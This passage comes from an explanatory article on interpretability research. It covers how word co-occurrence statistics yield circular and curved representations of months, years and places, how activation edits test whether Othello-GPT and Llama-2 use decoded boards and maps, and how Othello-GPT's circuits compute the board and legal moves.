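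The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate of +0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a slight saddle, like the "Pringle" shape that researchers have found in language models for the months of the year. The dot products also reproduce the table. For winter and summer, the contributions of the four eigenvectors add up to 0.25 − 0.70 + 0 + 0.05 = −0.4.

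### Years and places

Years don't repeat, so they lie on a line with two ends. Karkada and colleagues model their co-occurrence with a function that shrinks exponentially with distance, e^(−d/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, because the waves have to satisfy conditions at the two ends. A wave of frequency k has the eigenvalue

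λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²),

so fast waves carry much less weight than slow ones. The slowest wave mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest. The next is highest in the middle of the period and low towards both ends. Plotted against each other, the two draw an open curve like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

Places vary in two directions, so the slowest waves run across the map, for example from east to west and from north to south, and together they form a curved sheet. The exact formulas require evenly spaced points, but real places are unevenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues therefore built a table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically.

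### How a linear probe reads a curved shape

A linear probe can recover coordinates from these curves because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For positions x between −1 and 1, the standard series is

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

The probe estimates position by learning a weighted sum of the waves in the word vectors. The first sine alone accounts for 61% of the variance in position, the first three for 83%, and the first ten for 94%. Latitude, longitude or the year can therefore be linearly decodable even though no single wave varies linearly with it.

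Karkada and colleagues prove a general version. If a probe reads only the r strongest dimensions, its squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for positions along a line and 1/√r for positions on a plane. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about twice as many dimensions for years and four times as many for places. They tested the prediction for a line using their Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They trained probes on a random half of the years and tested them on the rest, and the errors fell roughly as predicted.

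This geometry may explain why the Llama-2 probes ordered places poorly within countries and failed on held-out continents. Distinguishing places within a country requires fast waves, which have little weight. Waves that add up to a straight line over the range a probe has seen also need not continue that line outside it. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet, and a model that stored only country membership would show both weaknesses too.

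### Checks on word vectors and language models

Karkada and colleagues built word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They left May out of the calculation that sets the axes, because "may" is also a common verb, and the months then formed the predicted circle. The years formed the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars, which disturb the rule that only the distance between two years matters.

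In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the activations for months and years had similar shapes. The fit was less clean, partly because the model processes a year one digit at a time, so 1735 and 1835 get similar activations for reasons unrelated to time.

For the American states, the strongest patterns in the word vectors, Gemma 2 and a separate text-embedding model resembled the theoretical waves. This is weaker evidence than the month and year results, because Karkada and colleagues chose the two parameters of the theoretical table by eye and compared the patterns visually. They also set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

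Storan and colleagues rederived the month result by a different mathematical route. On text8, the month vectors matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 after they shuffled the months' names. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 30 degrees for even spacing.

They also extended the theory from distance along a line or a ring to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere, which apply to maps of the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed those activations and, in five of the seven models, found the faster waves that the theory predicts for a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the average cosine between the three best-matching dimensions and the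 objects' true positions was 0.92.

Storan and colleagues then looked for the same sphere in plain text. Four public-domain guides to the night sky, totaling about 131,000 tokens, produced word vectors that matched the true positions at 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. In the much larger text8 corpus, co-occurrence showed no relation to position in the sky, mostly because the words had other meanings there. However, they had picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' co-occurrences correlated with the true positions, so some agreement was built in. At their threshold, about one book in 24 would pass by chance.

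Simulations suggest that a text collection 32 to 64 times as large would match the language model. If that is right, the model may simply have learned from more text about stargazing, though a simulation can't rule out that it did something more elaborate.

### Deleting the evidence

The theory as described so far predicts the circle from how often months appear with one another. Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on these counts. Their abstract describes removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but in the experiment they left the text unchanged and set all the month-with-month entries in the table to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as expected by chance. Vectors whose dot products matched the altered table exactly would show no relation between any two months.

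The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues erased entries from the table. Each word's vector had 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so the vectors could keep only the strongest patterns in the table, including the calendar. The dot products of the month vectors even came close to the original values of the erased entries.

The reason is that many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the reverse. To formalise this, Karkada and colleagues assume a hidden variable t, the time of year, and give each seasonal word i a peak time t_i. The word becomes more frequent near its peak:

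P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is a bump centred on zero. Averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j × (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K depends only on the time between the two peaks. The assumption about distance, which was the starting point for the months, now follows from the hidden variable and holds for every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, whereas the deletion changes only 12 × 12 entries. With enough seasonal words, its effect on the strongest eigenvectors becomes negligible.

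The invented seasons show this on a small scale. We can set all sixteen entries among the season names to zero and add four words, "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", that co-occur with the names and with one another exactly as the seasons did before. Vectors built from the two largest eigenvalues still put the season names on a circle, but its radius is 0.56 instead of 0.84. With five such words per season, the radius is 0.72.

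Karkada and colleagues ran a similar test on the Wikipedia table. With the month-with-month entries still at zero, they could recover the order of the months from the twelve months and only ten strongly seasonal words. They could not recover it when they used number words, from "one" to "seventeen", instead of the seasonal words. Word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen", are similarly robust. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a model to explain why they persist after all the word pairs in the relation are removed from the corpus.

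Barenholtz searched nearly 16,000 common words for those whose closeness to the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's list, measured with static word vectors, best tracked the places' coordinates. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were close to eastern places, words such as "ucla" and "purdue" were close to western ones, and "dengue" was close to southern ones. He selected these words for their extreme correlations, which reached 0.45, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure its overall strength.

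British spelling tracks longitude because of which countries use it, but Australia shares it with Britain despite being on the other side of the world. Two places can therefore have similar vocabularies without being close. This suggests a limit to the theory's assumption, because distance can't be the only thing that shapes the statistics.

### Two readings of one theory

A sceptic can take the theory to mean that no map-making computation is needed. Compressing a table of word counts produces the circle, the curve and the sheet, and a model with no layers that doesn't process context can do that. The kinks at the world wars support this reading, since the vectors follow how much people wrote about a period rather than the even passage of time.

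But the theory also attributes the order in the counts to a real variable, such as the season or a place's location, that affects which words people use. The deletion test favours this second reading, because the vectors recovered relations between months that the table no longer contained, which a list of memorised pairs could not do. Karkada and colleagues write that models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone, and cite how models arrange hues in a colour wheel. This is close to Sutskever's claim that text is a projection of the world.

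For months, years and places, compressing word statistics produces a representation that reflects the world, at least roughly. The same mathematics therefore fits both of the readings that Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted, and the choice they offered between superficial statistics and representations that reflect the real world is a false one in these cases. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an interpretable representation's emergence was surprising or inevitable. Here it was close to inevitable, so finding a decodable map is weak evidence about what else a language model has learned.

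### What the theory leaves out

The proofs cover only static word vectors. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 the bare token "May", its activation did not line up with the circle at any layer. When they gave it "The month of the year is May", the activation for "May" moved towards the circle over successive layers. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this movement. The theory also doesn't explain the part of Llama-2's lead over averaged word vectors that comes from processing names in context.

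The theory also covers only some kinds of words. Storan and colleagues point out that most word families may lack the symmetry it requires. They also note that applying it to a language model's activations rests on observation, not proof. Karkada and colleagues note that the geometry of hierarchical categories is still unexplained.

The theory doesn't cover the Othello board. Othello-GPT has one fixed vector for the move D3, but the disc on that tile can be the mover's in one position and the opponent's in the next. Co-occurrence might explain why neighbouring tiles get similar vectors, if players tend to fill them around the same time. It can't explain how the network represents who owns each disc, because that depends on the moves played in that particular game.

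## Interventions on the decoded representations

Word statistics explain why a probe can find a map in a language model, but neither they nor the probe's score show whether the model uses the map. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) give an extreme example of unused information in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. They trained networks on a version of Othello in which discs never change colour. Linear probes recovered the board perfectly, but they did equally well on a network with random weights, which can't use the board for anything.

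Each layer of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes there remains until a later layer cancels it, even if no layer reads it. To test whether later layers read the decoded board, researchers edit it in the network's activations during a run and leave the list of moves unchanged. If the network uses the decoded board to find legal moves, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the edited board; otherwise, they should stay the same.

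### Flipping one disc

In the sample game shown earlier, Black has played C4 and White C3, so it is Black's turn. Suppose a researcher edits D4 from white to black inside the network. The asterisks mark Black's legal moves:

```
      before the edit        D4 edited to black

      B C D E F              B C D E F
   2  . * . . .           2  * * . . .
   3  . W * . .           3  . W . . .
   4  . B W B .           4  . B B B .
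   5  . . B W *           5  . . B W *
   6  . . . * .           6  . . . * *
```

D3 stops being legal because it no longer outflanks a white disc. B2 and F6 become legal because, together with D4, they now outflank C3 and E5 respectively. No legal game reaches the edited board, because White has only two discs on it. Black's first move always leaves White with one disc, and White's reply adds a disc and flips at least one black disc, so White must have at least three.

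Li and colleagues make such an edit in five steps:

1. They give the network the list of moves and let it run up to a chosen layer.
2. They take the activation at the last move, read the board from it with the nonlinear probe, and compute a loss, a number that measures how far this reading is from the board they want.
3. They keep the probe's weights fixed and change the activation in small steps that lower the loss.
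4. They put the changed activation back, let the next layer run, and repeat the edit there and at every later layer.
5. They take the N tiles with the highest final scores, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and compare them with those legal moves.

Each small step in the third stage is

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where x is the activation, p(x) the probe's reading, B′ the edited board, L the loss and α the step size. This is gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, applied to an activation instead of to weights.

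They repeat the edit at several layers because it changes only the last position in the sequence, and attention in later layers still draws on the unedited earlier positions. In one example, they flipped the colour of C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe decoded the old colour again after the sixth. When they also edited C4 at further layers, the change persisted.

They score an edit by counting the illegal tiles among the top N and the legal tiles missing from it. In the example above, N is 5. An unedited network would choose its four original moves, including D3, which is now illegal, and one other tile. If that tile were B2 or F6, which are now legal, the score would be two errors. Otherwise it would be four. Errors always come in pairs because the top N and the list of legal tiles are the same length.

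Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that led to boards a legal game can reach and 1,000 that led to boards no legal game can reach. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the first set and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the second. Since errors come in pairs, the edited network got every legal move right on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

The unreachable boards are the harder test because they never appear in the training games, so the network can't have memorised which moves are legal on them. Its predictions have to come from rules about combinations of tiles that still apply to these boards.

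Li and colleagues also used the edits to test which discs a prediction depends on. For a given move, they changed the representation of each tile in turn and recorded how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move outflanked several discs in a row, only the nearest one mattered. This fits the rules, because changing the owner of a more distant disc leaves a shorter line that still makes the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, which makes sense for a network that predicts the moves of strong players.

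### Adding one vector

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with an addition. A linear probe has one vector for each tile and state. To make D4 a disc of the player to move, they scale the vector v for "D4 is mine" and add it to the activation at every layer:

x′ = x + αv.

To erase a disc on D4, "Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models" adds the vector for "D4 is empty". It uses Li's network and scoring method on 1,000 test cases. The table gives the average number of errors per case.

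| | No edit | Nonlinear probe, gradient descent | Linear probe, added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing a disc is a hard test because the move that placed it is still in the input and no move in Othello removes a disc. Even so, after the linear edit the model predicted exactly the right moves in at least 99% of cases.

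These results are better evidence of how the network stores the board than the probes' accuracy is. The best nonlinear probe for black and white and the best linear probe for mine and theirs differ by only about one percentage point (98.7% and 99.6%). Those scores measure what a probe can extract, while the edits test what the network's own later layers extract. The vector for "D4 is mine" is the same in every position, whichever player is to move, so if adding it works, the later layers must respond to something close to that direction.

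No fixed vector for "D4 is black" could work on both players' turns. When Nanda trained separate probes for each player's turns, their directions for black were nearly opposite, so adding a vector that makes a disc black on Black's turn would make it white on White's. Li and colleagues edited activations by gradient descent, which recalculates the direction for each activation and so can push one way on Black's turns and the other way on White's. Their successful edits were therefore compatible with a linear board representation, although they had seemed to support a nonlinear one.

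In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report from a University of Chicago research fellowship, Baldwin tested the other half of the relative encoding by editing the network's representation of whose turn it is. Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million random games and a linear probe that identified whether Black or White was to move with over 99% accuracy. Adding the "Black to play" vector after layer 1 changed the board that the probes decoded from the middle layers, so that discs swapped owners, and the predictions mostly became the other player's legal moves. In Baldwin's main example, the network also gave two illegal moves high probability because it had reconstructed the board incorrectly. Although the edit worked badly in the first few moves of a game, it suggests that the network uses the turn to work out who owns each disc, as one would expect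 if it stores discs as mine and theirs.

The error counts consider only which tiles rank highest. Baldwin points out that in Nanda's first edits, the newly legal moves had much lower probabilities than the moves that had been legal before. A top-N count can miss this difference, even though it means the edited network is not behaving quite as it would on a real board.

### Where edits stop working

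The success of an edit depends heavily on the layer where it starts. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4. Starting earlier hurt the results, which they attribute to the first layers not yet having formed a reliable board representation. Starting at the deepest layers changed the board but left the network too few layers to compute moves from it.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and edited the activation after B so that the linear probe decoded the board that A would have produced. They checked whether the network's scores for the tiles then resembled its scores after A. Over 50 games, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probe was 99.5% accurate there.

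Brodjian and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network they trained themselves. Edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, and single edits failed from the sixth layer onwards. Their explanation is that the network works out the board from earlier moves until about the middle layers, then computes the legal moves without attending to those earlier moves again. If so, the board remains decodable in Othello-GPT's last layers because nothing has deleted it, even though the network no longer uses it.

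Researchers disagree on whether one edit is enough. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network repairs its computation after a disturbance. Other researchers have seen such repair in language models and call it the Hydra effect. Baldwin and Brodjian's team got good results with a single edit, but they adjusted its size and tried several layers, which may account for the difference.

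Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked mainly early in the game, and suggested that late in the game the network may rely on surface statistics. However, when Nanda and colleagues made 1,000 edits after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They edited every layer and counted legal moves, whereas Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer and compared whole sets of scores. A weaker edit might well fail late in the game even if the network still uses its representation of the board.

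Baldwin also found that editing one tile can change the decoded state of others. In one position, flipping A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The probe showed that B2 had flipped as well, so the prediction was consistent with the board the edit had produced. The probe's vectors for neighbouring tiles overlap. Baldwin could not tell whether the network itself stores neighbouring tiles in overlapping directions or the probe had learned that one tile's state is a weak clue to another's. Li and colleagues had tried to prevent unintended changes by adding a penalty for changes to other tiles, but it didn't clearly help.

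Spillover makes it difficult to flip ten discs one by one, so Baldwin replaced the whole board at once. Baldwin multiplied a chosen board by the approximate inverse of the linear probe's weight matrix to get an activation, and overwrote all 512 numbers of the original activation with it. This destroys anything the probe doesn't capture, but the network still mostly separated legal from illegal moves. In about 28,000 replacements, layers 4 and 5 gave the fewest errors, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. So the later layers need little from the 512 numbers at the last position besides the board, at least for telling which moves are legal.

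The same method mostly failed on a property that Baldwin added on purpose. In a new set of games, each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. Probes on a network trained on these games identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. Probes on the network trained on ordinary games still reached 93%, because discs crowded into one corner reveal which corner is favoured. The probe therefore gained six of the seven points possible above this baseline. Editing the representation of the favoured corner sometimes changed the network's first choice, but the previously favoured move still ranked above other legal moves, and stronger edits made the network give all tiles similar probabilities. The edits also immediately disturbed the decoded board. A probe can therefore score well above its baseline and still not supply a direction that changes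 one property without changing others.

### Changing the rules of the game

Those failures all come from one set of rules. Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules of Othello but kept the network's design and training the same. In two of their three variants, a player may place a disc on any empty tile next to one of their own discs, with or without flips. The third variant keeps the normal placement rule but removes the flips, so each tile ends up the same colour in every game and only the order of the moves differs.

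The experiments used three kinds of edit. The linear edit makes the smallest change to the activation that causes a linear probe to decode the desired board. The gradient edit follows Li's method. The inverse map is a small network trained to produce an activation from a board, and its output replaces the original activation at one layer, much as in Baldwin's replacements.

The table shows how well each edit worked on the tiles whose legality it should change. A score of −1 means the predictions match the original board, and +1 means they match the edited one. The probe column shows how much a linear probe reduces error compared with always guessing each tile's most common state.

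| Rules | Linear probe | No edit | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | −0.93 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | −0.96 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.96 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The +0.82 for standard Othello means that the predictions were about ten times closer to the edited board than to the original. Edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, as in Li's experiment. In the other games, the board was just as decodable but most edits failed. Some scores in the middle rows are unstable. The score of the linear edit in the second row had a standard deviation of about 0.25 over three training runs, but the difference between the first and last rows is much larger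 than that.

Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. In the last game, a tile's colour never varies, so the network can predict legal moves without representing colour separately from the tile. An edit that gives D4 the "wrong" colour changes information the network doesn't need to predict legal moves. In standard Othello, discs change owners many times, and few summaries simpler than the full board would predict legal moves as well.

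The third row is harder to explain, because legal moves still depend on who owns each disc. But without flips, a disc's owner is whoever placed it, so the network could look up the owner among the earlier moves instead of storing a finished board at the latest move. One experiment partly fits this account. When the researchers wrote the inverse map's output at both the latest move and the move that had placed the disc, the score rose to +0.40.

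A failed edit can mean that the network doesn't use the property or that the researcher used the wrong editing method. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map to activations from a single point in play, it also worked in the game with adjacent placement and no flips, with a score of +0.86. The map worked at nearby moves by the same player but failed when the other player was to move. The network's activations could therefore support the edit, but a single map fitted to all stages of the game had not found the right change.

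### Neurons and maps in language models

Causal tests of language models' representations of place and time are less precise than those of Othello-GPT's board, because there is no list of legal moves to check an edit against. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe for place or date, and found some whose activity alone tracks these quantities fairly well. They then changed the activity of a few of these neurons in Llama-2-7B.

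One such neuron, in layer 19, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron's activity at a series of values and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for one song, one film and one book. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

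Forcing a neuron to a chosen value on every token changed the model's output, which is causal evidence that the probes alone could not provide. But the test covers three prompts that already give the century, and it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the neuron.

In a second experiment, closer to normal use, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where the loss on the next token rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. For one of the two "space neurons", the largest rise was 2.1, so the probability fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

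All ten contexts for that neuron concern climate, and in seven the missing token is a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for a type of tropical climate. Climate varies with latitude, so a neuron that mainly responds to tropical climates would look like a latitude neuron when plotted against a map. The other space neuron mostly affected mentions of Europe or its regions. Removing the first experiment's time neuron mostly harmed the model's recall of song and album titles, and only two of its ten contexts involved the digits of a year.

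The lists suggest that the model uses these neurons for something related to place or period. But they are weak evidence for a map or a timeline, because they show only the ten most affected contexts, and such a list can be made for any neuron. Gurnee and Tegmark claim that the neurons are very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features, which goes further than these experiments support.

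In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the representations of cities more directly. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), to predict the coordinates of cities. Some probes minimised distance on the globe instead of squared error in degrees, which deals with Davis's complaint about longitude because 180° east and 180° west then count as the same place.

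In the first test, a separate classifier guessed a city's country from the model's last layer. Chen and colleagues edited the activations in an earlier layer along the gradient of the coordinate probe. The classifier became more accurate when the edit moved the decoded position closer to the city's true location, and less accurate when it moved the position away. The second test used the model's own next-word predictions, such as a city's country, and gave the same pattern. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models have an internal model of space that "governs their behavior".

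The gain in accuracy is more informative than the loss, because damaging an activation tends to lower accuracy whatever the damaged part contains. The gain shows that the information a probe decodes as coordinates reaches later layers and affects the output. But a city's true coordinates nearly determine its country, so editing the activation towards them gives the model the answer.

The edits also don't show whether the model has a map or only a set of country labels. If it has only features such as "is in France", moving Lyon's decoded position towards its true latitude changes those features and makes the model more likely to answer "France". A better test would move Lyon's decoded position to a specific wrong place, such as the Nile valley, and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbours and directions change to match. Li and colleagues did this kind of test when they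 specified a false board, and Davis proposed a similar one for the misplaced cities.

### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit can also change the output through a path that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b. The value of a is +1 when D4 is mine and −1 when it is theirs, but no later layer uses it. The value of b is 0 in every real game, but an edit that changed it would affect the later layers.

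The sum a + b is a perfect probe, because b is always 0. To change its reading from +1 to −1 along the probe's direction, a researcher subtracts 1 from each number, which gives a = 0 and b = −1. The later layers respond to b, so the predicted moves change as expected. The edit appears to succeed even though the network never used either number to choose a move in real games. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such edits can mislead, and other researchers disputed how misleading they are.

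The danger that an edit works through a path the model doesn't normally use is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction makes the edit work. The Othello probes are trained only to decode the board, and a probe with a penalty on large weights would ignore any part of the activation that doesn't help with decoding. An unused path would also be unlikely to produce the correct legal moves on thousands of different boards, including ones that legal play can't reach. The objection is therefore weak for Othello but more serious for the language models, where there are fewer tests and the predictions are less specific.

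Brodjian and colleagues show a different way an edit can succeed without the network storing the property in question. They trained a network on Rayworld, a simulated flat world in which two discs move at constant speed. The network receives each moment as a row of 128 pixel values and predicts the next row. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and speeds with an R² of 0.87. But when they edited the activation so that the probe output exactly the position they wanted, the predicted row hardly changed.

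The inverse map did work, with a score of +0.59. Brodjian and colleagues traced its success to the network's rough draft of the next row of pixels, which is already present by the third layer. The inverse map succeeds from about that layer by writing a similar draft. It translates a disc's position into the picture that the network is about to produce, so the network can respond correctly without representing the position itself.

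They tested their explanation by changing how the network learns. In a version with 8 pixels per row, they drew each new row from a different viewpoint, which the network received only after it had fixed its summary of the past. The summary therefore had to work for every possible viewpoint, and a draft of the next picture was no longer enough. The linear edit's score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient edit's from −0.07 to +0.42. Networks may therefore be more likely to build an editable state when the task gives them no simpler way to predict.

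Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, argue that edits based on a trained probe may not match the way the model itself turns activations into predictions. Their method uses no probe. It changes the activations by gradient descent so that the model's own output gives a higher probability to one continuation and a lower one to another. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, it was more reliable than earlier methods. This makes it a good way to control a model, but it doesn't test a decoded board or map, because an edit optimized to change the output will often do so whatever the activations represent.

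Even the best Othello edits last for only one prediction if the list of moves is left unchanged. Li and colleagues change the activation at the latest move but not the list, so as the game continues, the network can work out the original board again from the list. Brodjian and colleagues got edits to last over several steps only by rewriting the history as well. The edits therefore show that Othello-GPT uses a board to choose its next move, but they don't test whether it can update a changed board by the rules of the game.

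## How Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves

The board edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board to choose its moves, but not how it computes that board from the list of moves. A person would replay the game, turning discs over after each move. That takes up to 60 steps in a row, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. When it processes move 30, each layer can read only what the layers below wrote at earlier moves, so the board after move 29 is finished too late to help build the next one.

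Nanda pictured the network as modular, with many early circuits that together compute a single board and many late circuits that each use it. A circuit is a group of attention heads and neurons that performs one step of a computation. Later studies partly confirmed this division. They also found that both halves consist largely of rules for particular tiles, and that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves before it finishes computing the board. It is therefore debatable whether the network has learned the rules of Othello or many shortcuts that give the same answers.

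### Who has played where

The network stores the board linearly, so researchers can split a linear probe's output for a tile into the contributions of each head and neuron that has written to the residual stream. This lets them trace where the network's representation of the board comes from.

Empty tiles are the easiest case, since a tile stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues calculated what each first-layer attention head writes at later positions when it attends to a given move, and compared the result with the probe's direction for "this tile is empty". The average cosine across the 60 playable tiles was −0.862, so the heads write something close to the opposite, "someone has played here". A probe that only separates empty tiles from occupied ones is 76.8% accurate before these heads run and 98.9% accurate straight after.

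They then checked this on running games. They took 4,569 partial games that contained a chosen move, such as A4, and replaced it with another move that kept the game legal. Two of the eight heads registered A4 only when one player had made the move, and three others only when the other player had. These heads attend to every other move in the list, which picks out one player's moves. (This only works until someone passes.)

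In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that one first-layer head carries forward the tile played one move earlier, and another carries forward the tile played two moves earlier. They confirmed in 50 games that the network uses this mechanism, but only conjectured that the remaining heads handle older moves. A linked working note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, adds that the latest move's own vector marks its tile as just played, and that the first-layer heads pass this on to later positions.

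A single layer is therefore enough for the network to compute which player placed each disc. Garg's richest baseline uses much the same information and gets about 80% of tiles right, so the remaining layers mainly have to account for flips.

### Flipped discs

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so they scored the probe with F1, which combines the share of real flips it finds with the share of its reported flips that are real. F1 rose from 0.75 at the first layer they probed to 0.97 at the sixth.

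Later layers use this information. When Nanda and colleagues picked a tile that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" vector from the residual stream, the network's predictions moved towards those for the board without that flip. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. Adding a vector for the disc's owner worked better, leaving 0.10 errors in the earlier experiments, so the "flipped" vector probably isn't the network's only record of the change.

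It is surprising that the network represents flips, because a player would use them to update the previous board, and the network can't update boards one move at a time. But a record of the flips at each move might be useful at later moves, because attention can collect information from many earlier moves at once. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tested rules of the form "a given number of discs flip in this direction before the line reaches a disc of the player who just moved". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* credits Maar with identifying circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones.

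### A rule that is often right

Lin and colleagues worked out one of the steps by which the early layers estimate flips. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (they number the layers from 0 to 7) implements this rule:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

After the move on A4, it is the other player's turn, so the discs of the player who made that move are labeled "theirs". The rule doesn't have to check D4 because it is one of the four central tiles, which always hold discs. Another neuron, in layer 0, blocks neuron 421 if B4 does not come before A4 in the move list.

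The rule ignores colours, so it is sometimes wrong. In both of these cases Black plays A4, and White is next to move:

```
                        A B C D E F
   Case 1   before      . W W W B .
            after A4    B B B B B .     rule is right

   Case 2   before      . W W W W .
            after A4    B W W W W .     rule is wrong
```

In the second case A4 is legal because of some other line, and nothing in this row flips. The neuron still pushes the three white discs towards "theirs", and other neurons have to counteract it. Lin and colleagues found that in such cases the network gets these tiles right only in later layers. More generally, the decoded state of a tile often switches back and forth through layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if the network adds up many rules that are each usually right.

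Neuron 421 also covers only one stretch of one row. The network needs a different neuron for the same situation a row higher. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the note that first described the rule, suggests that the network builds the whole board from many similar small circuits, but leaves this unverified. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT learned "a bag of independent heuristics", though they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

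### Patterns that make a move legal

Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns on the board that make a move legal, each a line of an empty tile, one or more of the opponent's discs and a disc of the player to move. Across 60,000 positions, they found 610 neurons that each detected, with an F1 above 0.99, whether any of a small group of patterns that make the same move legal was present. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when they lowered the F1 cut-off to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to several moves.

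These figures probably understate the coverage. Counting the patterns by hand gives 1,036 only if the count includes 76 that begin on a central tile. Those 76 can never occur because the central tiles are never empty. Excluding them leaves 960 patterns and raises the two shares to about 81% and 98%.

When Lin and colleagues switched off individual pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the probabilities of other moves barely changed. In layer 7, switching one off raised the matching move's probability by 15 points, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons even out the probabilities, since the network trained on random games in which every legal move was equally likely.

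The word "heuristic" covers two different things here. Neuron 421 implements an approximate rule that is often right, while the pattern neurons are close to exact. If the network's board is correct and every pattern has a neuron, a move is legal exactly when at least one of its neurons fires. Together, the pattern neurons implement Othello's placement rule case by case. The evidence for rough shortcuts therefore comes mainly from how the network computes the board. The exception is the "clock" neurons that Lin and colleagues found, which respond to the number of moves played, regardless of which moves they were. These could help predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game.

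### Legal moves before the board

If the network computed legal moves only from a complete representation of the board, that representation would have to form first. To test this, Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes classified all 64 tiles correctly. They also applied the network's final scoring step to the residual stream at each layer and recorded the earliest layer at which the N top-scoring tiles were exactly the N legal moves.

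In the first half of the game, Othello-GPT usually had the correct board at an earlier layer than the correct legal moves. From about move 30, this order was reversed in some positions, and such positions became more common as the game went on. Othello-GPT therefore does not always compute the board before the legal moves.

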